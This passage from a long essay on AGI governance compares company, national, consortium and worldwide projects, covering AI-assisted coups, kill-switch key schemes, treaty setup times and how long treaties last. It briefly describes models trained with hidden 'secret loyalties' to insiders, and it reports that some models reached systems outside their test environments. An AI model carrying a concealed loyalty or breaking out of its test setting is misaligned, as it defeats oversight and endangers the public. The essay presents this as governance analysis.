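MacAskill and Hadshar think a company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its government starts with far more force and can monitor or seize it. Other countries might restrain a single government by threatening war or cutting off chip supplies, but they would find it harder to restrain a consortium that included the main chip-producing countries. A consortium is therefore the hardest form to check from outside, and its safety depends on its members checking each other.

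The two authors still prefer a consortium of democracies, and explain why with a simple calculation. Suppose each leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If k leaders have to cooperate to do it, the chance that all of them want to is 0.2ᵏ, which is 20% for one leader and 0.16% for four.

The risk depends on how many members must cooperate, so adding members does not necessarily lower it. MacAskill's draft treaty could leave the United States with two thirds of the votes, in which case the risk would still be 20%. The calculation also assumes that leaders act independently. If there were a 5% chance of a crisis that pushed all of them towards emergency rule together, the risk would be at least 5% however many members there were. A reader of the note made a similar point about failures that happen together, and suggested designing global governance to survive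 as many of them as possible.

Hadshar and Davidson think merging the Western projects would probably be harmful overall because it would concentrate power, though they are very unsure. Their view is compatible with MacAskill and Hadshar's preference for a consortium, because the first note is about whether to create a single project and the second is about who should run a project that might come to rule the world.

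#### Coups assisted by AI

A coup normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, but obedient AI could replace them. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, is about this danger.

The simplest route is for a chief executive or president to have the systems openly trained to obey them. Another is a secret loyalty, which a few insiders train into a model that appears to serve everyone. Forethought argues that a secret loyalty is easier to hide in a single project, because fewer people outside the project have the skill to find it. A single project could also keep its best systems to itself, while a company with competitors has to sell good models or lose customers. The single project's leaders would probably also be closer to the president, who has time to deal closely with only a few projects.

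More projects also mean more leaders and engineers who might attempt a coup. Rival projects protect the public only if their models are good enough to expose or resist the leading project's models. If one company were far ahead during an intelligence explosion, the others would add little protection.

### Who could defeat each check

Every form of project has some internal check on its leaders, but some of these checks take very few people to defeat.

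| Form | Main check | Who could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Open company | Company and host government can each refuse to build or release a system | The chief executive and the president together |
| Company bound by a trust or nonprofit | Independent directors | Staff and suppliers who threaten to leave; management that withholds information |
| Allied consortium | Six of nine founding governments must agree | The United States alone, if the treaty omits this rule; the contractor that trains the models |
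| National project | Congress and the courts | A president with a loyal majority in Congress, or one who keeps the work secret |
| Worldwide body | Oversight by member states | The few states and staff with access to the research |

Bostrom's double veto fails if the company and the president act together, or if either grows strong enough to overrule the other. As a further safeguard, he suggests that several countries each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the project's data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed four messages, the project would stop if six or more countries withheld theirs.

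In MacAskill's consortium, the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. If each leader could use them alone, New Zealand could halt the project, so Bostrom's threshold seems better. Forethought also proposes that at least six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the models' weights. Both plans depend on who physically controls the machines. A project has to decrypt a model to run it, and staff at an American data centre might then copy it to computers without a lock.

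Independent directors have the legal power to stop a project, but they rely on managers to tell them what it is doing. OpenAI's board also learned in 2023 that a legal decision has little effect if staff and suppliers can leave. Independent directors are probably better at preventing gradual neglect of the mission than at stopping a determined chief executive.

Courts need a plaintiff, evidence and time. Anthropic waited about five months for a California judge to rule on its blacklisting, while most of the danger in Gan's scenario falls within three months. A legislature can act without waiting for a lawsuit, but its strongest power is usually control over funding. That power doesn't work against a project that earns its own revenue. It also failed in the Manhattan Project, when almost no members of Congress knew what they were funding.

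Hadshar and Davidson suggest ways to make a single project less dangerous. Many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could stop the project from lobbying or investing in the media. But a powerful project could persuade the government to drop these safeguards. A company that faces real competitors has to keep selling good products to survive, whatever the government decides.

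### Restricting only AI that automates AI research

MacAskill proposed a middle course in January 2026, in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. An international project would have a monopoly only on large training runs meant to produce AI that can meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or that can create other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Everyone else could still build models for other purposes.

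He singles out AI research because automating it would make progress explosive. A small lead could then become a decisive advantage, and governments would have little time to respond. Other AI abilities would help people cope, and he wants governments to speed up their development with grants, prizes and promises to buy. His examples include AI for forecasting, policy analysis and finding agreements that benefit both sides. Countries and companies outside the project would still profit from AI, so they would have less reason to race against the project.

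There are two ways to enforce the restriction. Companies could need a permit for every training run above a computing threshold, and get one only if they accepted oversight and agreed not to improve the automation of AI research. Alternatively, the law could forbid large models that improve this automation, without requiring permits. MacAskill considers permits more restrictive and a prohibition alone riskier. Only a handful of companies can afford runs this large, so inspectors could test models at intervals during training or work inside the companies.

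#### Can anyone draw the line?

MacAskill is uncertain whether the restriction is technically feasible, and a reader of his note doubted that anyone could define the forbidden ability clearly. AI research consists largely of programming, mathematics and running experiments, and ordinary customers pay for all of these. Rendall and colleagues say that coding agents are already crucial to AI engineering. A ban on any model that noticeably helps with AI research would therefore cover many commercial products. A ban only on models that fully automate the research would spare those products, but it might not take effect until the explosion was about to start.

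MacAskill answers that fraud is illegal even though no law defines every case of it. The comparison works for a company that deliberately trains an AI researcher and leaves records of its intentions, but it is less helpful when a company trains a better programmer and then finds that the model can also do research. Prosecutors also usually deal with fraud after it has happened, which would be too late here.

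Regulators might draw a better line by regularly testing models' abilities than by judging intentions. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) names British and American government institutes that already evaluate such abilities. Regulators could, for example, stop a run once a model completed research projects that take a skilled team several weeks. Any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, and outsiders might push an approved model past it with further training, a problem MacAskill acknowledges.

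He also expects companies to have little reason to cheat, since they could earn large profits without automated research. That seems optimistic if, as Mowshowitz concluded, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes limiting computing whatever its purpose, which avoids the need to judge intentions but would also prevent many useful new models.

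The middle course would ease the race in ordinary products, but it would do much less to prevent concentrated power. The project would still have a monopoly on automated research, the one ability that MacAskill thinks could turn a small lead into a decisive advantage. To remove that danger, governments would have to restrict the project's own use of automated research as well.

### Evidence that could favour one side

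Whether a merger is worthwhile depends mostly on how far ahead the leader is. A developer two years ahead can already pause, so a merger would add to its power without adding much safety. If several developers are within months of each other, a merger or a common rule could gain time, provided it covers the nearest foreign rival. MIRI's researchers estimate that the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind, so a merger of American companies alone would probably not allow a long pause.

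Nobody can measure the lead well. Rendall and colleagues note that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of what models can do are imprecise. They also cite analysts who think spying could make any advantage short-lived. Better tests and fewer thefts would strengthen the case for a single project, because its leaders would know how long they could safely wait.

Detection matters for the same reason, since a legal monopoly gives little freedom to pause if its leaders suspect that someone is secretly training a rival model. Records of chip sales would help, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends in its proposals on automated AI research that the American export-control bureau track these sales. The known limits of satellite detection suggest that inspectors could find a large commercial rival much more easily than a small project protected by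 a government.

The case for a single project would be weaker if governments showed that they could hold several developers to the same limit on the pace of development, because most of the safety benefit would then be available without a monopoly. Governments could try this first and merge the projects later if it failed. Splitting a merged project would be much harder, since its staff would all know the same methods and its leaders might refuse to give up control.

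## How fast each arrangement could be set up

Governments that wanted a common limit on AI development, or a single merged project, would need to agree on it before one developer was far ahead of the rest. Earlier agreements give a rough idea of how long that takes. In the table below, "first proposal" means the first public call for the arrangement by a government or a well-known figure. The last date is when the arrangement first did something its founders intended it to do. Intelsat's dates come from Forethought, and most of the United Nations dates come from van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter*.

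| Arrangement | First proposal | Signature | Entry into force | First working operation | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's listing | 26 October 2026, public prospectus | None | None | 19 November 2026, first trading | 24 days |
| United Nations | October 1943, the four main Allies | June 1945 | October 1945 | January 1946, first General Assembly | 2 years 3 months |
| Anthropic as a company | 2020, founders leave OpenAI | 2021, incorporation | 2021 | March 2023, first public Claude model | 2 to 3 years |
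| Intelsat, interim agreement | May 1961, President Kennedy | August 1964 | August 1964 | April 1965, first satellite | 3 years 11 months |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | December 1953, President Eisenhower | October 1956 | July 1957 | 1959, first safeguards agreement | Over 5 years |
| CERN | December 1949, the physicist Louis de Broglie | July 1953 | September 1954 | August 1957, first accelerator | 7 years 8 months |
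| Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958, Ireland | July 1968 | March 1970 | February 1972, first inspection agreement under the treaty | 13 years 4 months |
| ITER fusion reactor | November 1985, the Soviet Union | November 2006 | October 2007 | Planned for 2034 | About 49 years |

Founders can create a company within weeks, but Anthropic took about two years to release a model. The 24-day figure for its listing excludes the time spent on confidential drafts beforehand. Companies are faster to set up than treaties mostly because the leading AI developers already exist.

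The UN's setup time would be more than four years longer if counted from 1939, when American officials began planning it. Intelsat looks faster if the count starts with the American satellite law of August 1962, two years before governments signed the interim agreement.

In both of the fastest international cases, one country did much of the drafting and wanted to finish quickly. Telephone companies planned to expand their transatlantic cables greatly by 1966, which might have ruined the market for satellites, so the US government pressed AT&T to tell its European partners that it preferred satellites. COMSAT had already ordered the first satellite by the time governments signed the agreement. ITER's partners had no such deadline and argued until 2005 over whether to build the reactor in France or Japan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest match for a ban on superintelligence because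 it was meant to restrict states, not to build something. It took more than thirteen years.

The table also includes only successes, because a failed negotiation leaves no founding date. The Baruch Plan never took effect. Governments signed the Havana Charter for an International Trade Organization in March 1948, but in 1950 the Truman administration stopped seeking approval from Congress. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force. Two of the six international arrangements in the table were working within four years, and adding these three failures makes it two of nine. The nine are not a random sample, so the fraction is not a forecast, but a government that relied only on the table's dates would plan too optimistically.

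### How governments drafted the UN Charter

Delegates from fifty countries met in San Francisco on 25 April 1945 and signed the United Nations Charter, which runs to about 9,000 words, on 26 June. The conference took only two months, but most of the text had been drafted earlier. Leo Pasvolsky, an official at the US State Department, began work on it in 1939 and, after a pause, resumed in earnest in 1942. A special subcommittee then met 45 times in nine months and gave President Roosevelt a draft in March 1943. By the end of that year the draft had all the main parts: a small council with a veto for the great powers, an assembly of all members, a secretariat and a court.

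British officials under Gladwyn Jebb did much of the other preparation. They sometimes let the Americans take the credit because they thought this would help the plan in Washington. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China agreed on an outline at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington between August and October 1944. At the San Francisco conference, these four could block amendments from smaller countries. Campaign groups won a human rights commission and a formal role for non-governmental organisations, but the conference ignored them on security and the veto. American spies read other delegations' cables, which made bargaining easier for the United States.

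The organisers worked just as hard on ratification. After the First World War the Senate had refused to let the United States join the League of Nations, so Roosevelt and Truman gave leading Republicans major roles in the talks. The State Department sent the Dumbarton Oaks text to more than 1.25 million people. The Senate approved the charter by 89 votes to 2 about a month after the signing, and by 24 October enough other countries had ratified it for it to take effect. Van der Merwe and Hadshar call their conclusions tentative, but the dates show that the San Francisco conference took two months, after three years of drafting and before four months of ratification.

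### A one-month convention

MacAskill has sketched a plan for an even shorter conference, though he does not currently intend to develop it. Governments would define a threshold for the start of an intelligence explosion, and a panel of experts would decide when AI had reached it, using AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic data as guidelines. The United States would promise beforehand that, when the threshold was reached, it would pause frontier development for one month and host a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal model weights.

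The delegates would draft several treaties on matters that few laws now cover. MacAskill's examples include limits on further AI development, new weapons of mass destruction, resources in space, the rights of digital beings, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. The United States would probably still make the final decisions.

He gives several reasons for waiting until the threshold. Politicians can plan around a definite event more easily than a gradual acceleration. By then, delegates would understand the problem better and could use capable AI to help with the drafting. Other countries could still threaten to withhold essential equipment, which would give the US government a reason to bargain. AI researchers could force a pause by agreeing in advance to stop work if the government refused one.

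Judging by the San Francisco conference, a month is enough only for the final stage. Delegates there had two months to finish a single charter, and four governments had already settled its main parts. MacAskill expects that planning a convention would get people to prepare drafts early, as usually happens with national constitutions. Forethought similarly argues for designing an AGI consortium now, in case leaders suddenly decide to set one up. But Pasvolsky had the support of a government department and a president who wanted the result. Drafts by independent researchers would help much less if no government had adopted them before the month began.

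The pause would be hard to verify in time. MIRI's draft treaty gives governments 120 days just to find their large computing clusters and put them in declared facilities. That is four times as long as the whole convention, so a register of chips would have to exist beforehand. Ratification would also take longer than the pause, unless the countries extended the pause, which MacAskill thinks they might.

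Another objection is that the plan would work only if the intelligence explosion happened at medium speed. If AI went from the threshold to superintelligence in days, the delegates would arrive too late, and if it took many years, governments could manage through ordinary politics. MacAskill accepts this but thinks it will most likely take months or a few years. The leader also needs to be more than a month ahead. An American pause would stop all American developers together, so only the gap with China matters, which MIRI's researchers put at about six months.

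One reader worried that the panel might declare an explosion because models had passed some benchmark, even though progress was not exploding. The reader also worried that leaders might wait for a threshold that never came and neglect slower dangers. But the same reader thought doubt about an explosion might help, because countries that don't expect one might make larger concessions, thinking they would never have to honour them.

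Preparation could solve most of these problems, but it could not ensure that the United States keeps the treaties after the month ends. If the country then gained overwhelming power, nobody could force it to comply. MacAskill replies that it might choose to comply, or that the treaties could require further development to take place in an international project. A joint project would be a safeguard only if the other members already held part of the equipment, and no convention could arrange that in four weeks.

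### Legal shortcuts

Negotiators can save time by leaving countries out, as the United States did when it kept the Intelsat talks away from the UN. But an agreement does not bind the countries outside it. Satellite negotiators could accept this because the Soviet Union was well behind and had little need for an international system. An AI agreement without China would not bind the country most likely to catch up.

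Interim agreements let work start before the hard questions are settled. Eleven European governments signed one for CERN in February 1952. The provisional council it created chose the Geneva site that October, nearly two years before the permanent convention took effect. But interim agreements leave the final terms uncertain, and one side may gain from delaying them. The United States accepted an interim agreement for Intelsat, but Forethought points out that the US might refuse one on AGI if it expected its lead to grow.

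States can also apply a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began this way in January 1948, just over two months after governments signed it. Members could keep existing laws that conflicted with many of its rules, and any of them could leave on 60 days' notice. GATT was meant as a stopgap until the International Trade Organization opened, but that organisation never did, and GATT applied provisionally for 47 years. A provisional AI agreement could take effect within weeks of signature, but a government could leave it almost as quickly.

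Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. Presidents can move faster by making an executive agreement instead, either with the approval of ordinary majorities in both houses or on their own authority. The 1964 Intelsat agreement bound the United States on the day of signature, without a Senate vote, because Congress had already passed the satellite law. An agreement made on the president's authority alone is the quickest to make but the weakest. It cannot provide money or override a statute, so it could not by itself fund a trillion-dollar consortium or ban private training runs. The next president can usually cancel it too. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement by executive action in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

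The fastest route is to join a body that already exists. Syria acceded to the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and agreed to apply it at once. Inspectors were able to reach Damascus by 1 October because the convention's organisation already had trained staff, equipment and procedures. They had to start from Syria's own list of its weapons, which turned out to be incomplete. AI has no comparable inspectorate, so a government that wants a fast agreement later could prepare by funding an inspectorate now.

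### How far AI moves in the meantime

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. Several readings from 2026 suggest that this length doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double six times, a 64-fold increase, in the two years that passed between the satellite law and Intelsat's interim agreement. Models that now manage 16-hour tasks would manage 1,024-hour tasks, about half a working year, by the end of such a period.

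The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's January 2026 table gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, which would mean growth by a factor of nearly 300 in two years. With a doubling time of seven months, roughly the pace from 2019 to 2025, the factor would be only 11, and the same model would reach tasks that take about a month. A later correction lowered METR's figures for recent models by up to 20%.

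The newest models are also the hardest to measure. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it put one model at or above that level in May 2026. Its tasks come mostly from software work with clear success criteria. A model that fails half the time may be of little use for a six-month project, and a 64-fold increase in task length does not make a model 64 times as powerful.

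Even at the slower pace, though, negotiators who took two years would end up writing rules for systems quite unlike those they started with. A two-month conference would span only half a doubling, or growth by a factor of 1.4. Governments therefore have much more to gain from preparing drafts beforehand than from shortening the conference.

### What governments agreed quickly in 2026

The White House produced its Accord on Super Intelligence without a statute or treaty. The heads of six companies signed it on 29 September, after three of the companies disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies promised four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board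 committee. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirement, so no agency can fine a company for skipping an audit. Investors might be able to sue a listed company that falsely claimed to have done one. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and, for now, the standard it is audited against.

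On 3 December officials met the companies and set dates for the accord's auditors and board committees, Reuters reported. The auditors are due by 31 December, 93 days after the signing, and the companies promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Trump announced a federal Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, which is due to report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February, according to Crowell & Moring. If the companies meet the 31 December deadline, they will have outside auditors sooner than almost any legislature could have required them, though it is not yet clear what the auditors will be allowed to see.

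The United States and China also moved quickly. During Xi Jinping's state visit in late September, they agreed on a dialogue about AI risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither government has promised to limit its models, admit inspectors or slow AI development.

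The planned US-China AI incident channel needs more work before it can be used to send useful warnings. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked what would count as an incident and who would staff each end. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then need a common threshold for notifying each other of incidents, and technical staff to run the line. The American-Soviet hotline of 1963 was simpler to set up. Its founding memorandum specified the circuits and teleprinters, and the line opened ten weeks after the signing.

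Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington tightened its chip controls. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision by AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that officials had set the next round of the US-China AI dialogue for 27 November. These meetings could eventually produce the drafts and personal contacts that a treaty needs. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times.

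### A company first and a treaty later

Bostrom would start with a company. He argues that this can begin immediately, whereas an agency like the nuclear inspectorate might take years or decades to set up. Investors and founders would form the AGI company under ordinary corporate law, and officials would add informal pledges to respect its property. International rules could then develop gradually while the company operated. If many governments later became willing to sign a treaty, they could use it to secure the company's legal position and set wider rules for AI.

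The United States set up its satellite company before governments signed an international agreement. The Pentagon had favoured private ownership in 1961 partly because it feared that legislation would take too long. Congress legislated anyway, creating COMSAT, which sold shares to the public in June 1964, two months before governments signed the Intelsat agreement. Shareholders did not block that agreement or the later one that ended COMSAT's role as manager. But the law that created COMSAT directed it to work with other countries, so investors knew about the treaty plan when they bought shares.

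Bostrom does not discuss whether the early owners of an AGI company would block a treaty. His model depends on influential shareholders opposing confiscation, and they would also have reason to oppose any treaty that lowered the value of their shares. They would probably welcome a treaty that protected the company from seizure or restrained its competitors, but they would fight one that capped training, gave votes to foreign governments or moved the models into a consortium. Setting up the company first therefore makes some treaties easier to reach and others harder, including most of those that would slow development or share control.

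Owners cannot vote on a treaty, but they can lobby the senators who do. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can defeat a treaty. Blocking an agreement approved by ordinary legislation would usually take 41, because the Senate normally requires 60 votes to end debate. Owners could also demand compensation if a treaty took their property. COMSAT raised about $2 billion in today's money, while Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, so buying out the owners would now cost far more. Foreign shareholders, whom Bostrom wants to attract, could also lobby their own governments.

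Governments could reduce this problem by acting before more shares are sold. OpenAI is still unlisted, and its charter could commit the company to accepting a later safety treaty if the treaty applies equally to all leading developers. Official pledges against confiscation could make an exception for such a treaty. Buyers would then pay a price that already allowed for the treaty, much as COMSAT's investors did. The exception would have to be narrow, because the pledges would give investors very little protection if a government could call any measure a safety treaty.

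## How long the rules would last

Rules that take effect in time can still end too soon if they are amended, if members leave or if practice gradually departs from them. Governments may also dissolve the organisation that runs them.

Amendment is the main threat to company charters, because the people who would gain from a change often hold the votes to make it. OpenAI, for example, lawfully replaced its capped returns with ordinary shares. A charter can make amendment harder by requiring a supermajority or the consent of a special shareholder, but drift then becomes the greater danger, because trustees may never use their powers.

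A legislature can repeal a statute by an ordinary majority, but a president can stop enforcing it much faster. In April 2024 Congress banned the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law the following January. President Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it for about a year, until a deal for TikTok's American business closed in January 2026. Congress did not repeal the law during that time. A statute limiting an AI project that the president favoured could go unenforced in the same way.

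Treaties are hard to amend because many governments have to ratify each change. Governments that dislike a treaty therefore tend to leave or neglect it. The UN Charter still provides for armed forces under a Military Staff Committee of the great powers, but van der Merwe and Hadshar note that the committee was effectively defunct by 1948.

### What the survival statistics show

In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist, at an average age of 23. That average leaves out the survivors, so it understates how long organisations usually last.

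Successors replaced 61 of these organisations, and 40 merged with others or joined them, which together make up nearly half of the deaths. Members dissolved 58, and 48 lapsed after ten years without activity. Only four ended because their founding treaties expired. About a fifth of the 561 therefore ended without a merger or a successor.

An interim AGI agreement might need to last only five or ten years, and few organisations die that young. Of the 561, 47 died within a decade of their founding, or about 8%. But the risk rises steeply in bad times. In the 1980s about 5% of existing organisations died, compared with 29% in the 1940s. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also looked at the 47 organisations that existed on the eve of the First World War and counted 16 as casualties of it:

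| Type of organisation | Existed in 1914 | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 2 | 2 |
| Economic | 10 | 6 |
| Social | 12 | 4 |
| Technical | 19 | 2 |
| Judicial or general | 4 | 2 |

The technical organisations that survived, such as the Universal Postal Union, did useful work that had little effect on the balance of power. They also tended to have worldwide membership. Across the two centuries, having ten more members was associated with about a 27% lower risk of an organisation ending, but successful organisations also attract members, so size may be partly a result of success.

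An AGI consortium would look more like the organisations that did not survive, because it would have a small, restricted membership and great military importance. An intelligence explosion would put it under strains closer to those of a war than of an ordinary decade, so a one-in-three risk seems a better starting point than 8%, although the one-in-three figure comes from 47 organisations in a single war. The pattern also suggests that, as a precaution, governments could give the less contentious tasks, such as testing standards and incident reports, to a separate technical body with worldwide membership, which might outlive the consortium.

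An organisation can also survive without working well. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined 70 organisations that were meant to promote free trade between their members. She classed about 52% as functioning, 10% as dead and 38% as "zombies", which were still somewhat active but whose members traded less with each other than the size of their economies and the distances between them would predict. This test is crude, because trade can be low for reasons the organisation can't change.

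Gray attributes the difference largely to staff and whether they can act without political interference. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was fairly prosperous by regional standards. As poverty and crime there worsened, the secretariat struggled to fill senior posts. An AI inspectorate would have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more than governments do. It could keep meeting and publishing reports long after it had lost the people who understood the models.

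#### Constitutions

National constitutions may be a closer comparison for a project that could grow into a government. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* puts their mean lifespan since 1789 at only 17 years. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a later book by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton on the same data, reports that only half last more than 19 years. Cambridge University Press's description of the book gives nine years, so the median is less certain than the mean. The review *How old is your constitution?* (2009) notes that Haiti and the Dominican Republic together account for about 7% of all constitutions and pull the averages down. Even so, only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had reached their hundredth year by 2014, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014).

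Elkins and colleagues regard ambitious leaders as a main threat to constitutions, and they find that wars and other crises make collapse more likely. An AGI project would face both dangers. They also find that constitutions last longer when many groups took part in writing them and when they are detailed and reasonably easy to amend. The American constitution has lasted despite having none of these features.

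The finding about amendment suggests that a project's charter may last longer if it has a workable amendment procedure than if nobody can amend it. People who can change a rule they dislike have less reason to overthrow the whole arrangement. However, these statistics count an amended constitution as a survivor, so they do not show whether the particular rules that outsiders cared about survived.

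### Why negotiators choose short terms

Negotiators sometimes want their rules to end early. Oliver Hart, who co-developed the theory of amoral drift, also developed the theory of incomplete contracts with Sanford Grossman and John Moore. The latter theory starts from the fact that no contract can cover every possible event. The parties fail to foresee some events and describe others too vaguely for a court to judge. When the contract does not cover an event, whoever controls the relevant assets decides what to do.

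Gaps in a treaty can discourage investment. Suppose an ally spends $100 billion on equipment that is useful only inside a shared AI project, and expects $180 billion in benefits. Once the ally has spent the money, the host state can use a gap in the treaty to demand half the benefits in return for continued access. The ally accepts, because $90 billion is better than nothing, and ends up $10 billion worse off than if it had never joined. An ally that foresees this will refuse to invest, even though the project would have benefited both sides. It might join if it owned the equipment and could use it for other things, since it could then reject the demand.

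The political scientists Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal applied similar reasoning to treaties in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001). They expect states to want more flexibility when the future is uncertain and when governments disagree about how to divide the gains. They expect less flexibility in agreements with many members, because renegotiating is harder with more parties. An escape clause lets a government suspend a rule temporarily, as when trade agreements allow emergency tariffs against a surge of imports. Renegotiation changes the rule itself, and a fixed term forces members to consider it.

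If a government sees a 40% chance that a rule will cost it $10 billion a year, its expected loss under a fixed twenty-year treaty is $80 billion. If the members correct the rule after five years, the expected loss falls to $20 billion, so the government should want the revision unless the talks would cost it more than $60 billion.

The calculation assumes that the talks succeed. A member that profits from the faulty rule has no reason to give it up unless it would do worse if the talks failed. Gray similarly criticises the rational design school for assuming that states will renegotiate an organisation that has stopped working, when they may instead let it drift. The case for short terms is still strong for AGI, because uncertainty is extreme and the first members would probably be few. But companies and governments may hesitate to build plants that take ten years to pay off if the rules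 expire in five.

### Two promises of later revision

The founders of both Intelsat and the United Nations accepted unequal terms partly because they could revisit them later. Intelsat's members did so and cut the American vote to 40%. UN members have never held their review conference.

The interim Intelsat agreement named the United States as convenor and set a date for the first report. According to Forethought, it also required the permanent agreement to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, to protect the members' investments, and to let all parties contribute to policy.

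Article 109 of the UN Charter was much weaker. It guaranteed only that, if no review conference had met by 1955, the question of holding one would go on the General Assembly's agenda, though the Stimson Center's *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* describes the conference as meant to take place by then. A majority of the Assembly and any seven members of the Security Council could then call one. In 1955 the Assembly decided in principle to hold a conference, but it put off choosing a date and has never chosen one. Calling a conference now takes two thirds of the Assembly and any nine Council members, as Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's *Reviving the UN Charter After 80 Years* explains.

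Wording cannot be the whole explanation, because the strongest members could block changes in both cases. Amendments to the UN Charter need ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council. The permanent Intelsat agreement needed approval from members holding two thirds of the investment, so the United States could have blocked it and kept the interim terms.

The United States had reasons not to, because it wanted other countries to keep using the system and European governments were developing their own satellites. The permanent members of the Security Council had no similar reason to reopen the Charter. A conference with one vote per country would probably have tried to reduce their privileges, and dissatisfied members could not credibly threaten to build a rival United Nations. In 1965 the permanent members did ratify an amendment that raised the number of elected Council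 seats from six to ten, but it left their vetoes intact.

Campaigners have recently revived the idea. Haner's *Momentum Finally to Change the UN Charter* reports that a coalition for an Article 109 conference launched in 2025 and that Brazil, India and South Africa have jointly called for one. Haner stresses that the permanent members cannot veto the conference. But they could still refuse to ratify whatever it proposed.

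A promise to renegotiate an AGI treaty would therefore need a named convenor, a date and some minimum terms. The weaker members would also need to still have something the strongest one wants when the date arrives. Intelsat members had their telephone traffic and ground stations to offer, but an ally that had mainly contributed money or research might have nothing comparable left once the models worked.

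### Leaving a treaty

Most treaties let members leave after giving notice, and major powers have used these clauses repeatedly.

| Agreement or body | Who left | Notice required | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations | Japan and Germany | Two years | 1935 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | United States | Six months | June 2002 |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles | United States | Six months | August 2019 |
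| Open Skies Treaty | United States | Six months | November 2020 |
| World Health Organization | United States | One year | January 2026 |
| Paris climate agreement, second exit | United States | One year | January 2026 |

The United States is due to leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, on 31 December 2026. In January 2026 President Trump also ordered the government to withdraw from 66 international bodies. Smaller states leave too when they feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in December 2025, after six months' notice, because they feared a Russian attack.

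When a state withdraws from an international organisation, the other members usually keep it going. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, counted more than 400 announced withdrawals between 1913 and 2022. In their survival analysis of 532 organisations, a withdrawal did not on average raise the risk that the organisation would die, and even several withdrawals had no strong effect. The risk did rise when a founding member left. It fell when an economically powerful member left, perhaps because the remaining members reformed the organisation or drew closer together, or because the powerful state later came back.

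That last result is not very reassuring for an AGI consortium. The United States would be a founder and the richest member, and under MacAskill's plan half of the computing power would be on its territory. The remaining members of the World Health Organization can still track diseases without the United States. A consortium that lost its American data centres, engineers and main contractor would still have its voting rules, but it might be unable to continue most of its work.

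Notice periods also give less protection when the technology moves fast. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2.8 during six months' notice and by a factor of eight in a year. A government could also prepare its own project in secret before giving notice. MIRI's draft would require departing countries to surrender their large computing clusters, but against a great power, even that rule would depend on the other members' willingness to enforce it.

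### When early rules last too long

Thomas Jefferson proposed that constitutions expire after nineteen years. He thought that "the dead should not rule the living", in the words of Zachary Elkins, quoted by the Illinois News Bureau. His argument applies especially strongly to AGI, because the founders would write their rules before seeing the technology's effects, and those who held power at the time would write most of them. The UN Security Council's permanent seats, for example, still reflect the alliance that won the Second World War, although many of the UN's 193 members did not exist as states in 1945.

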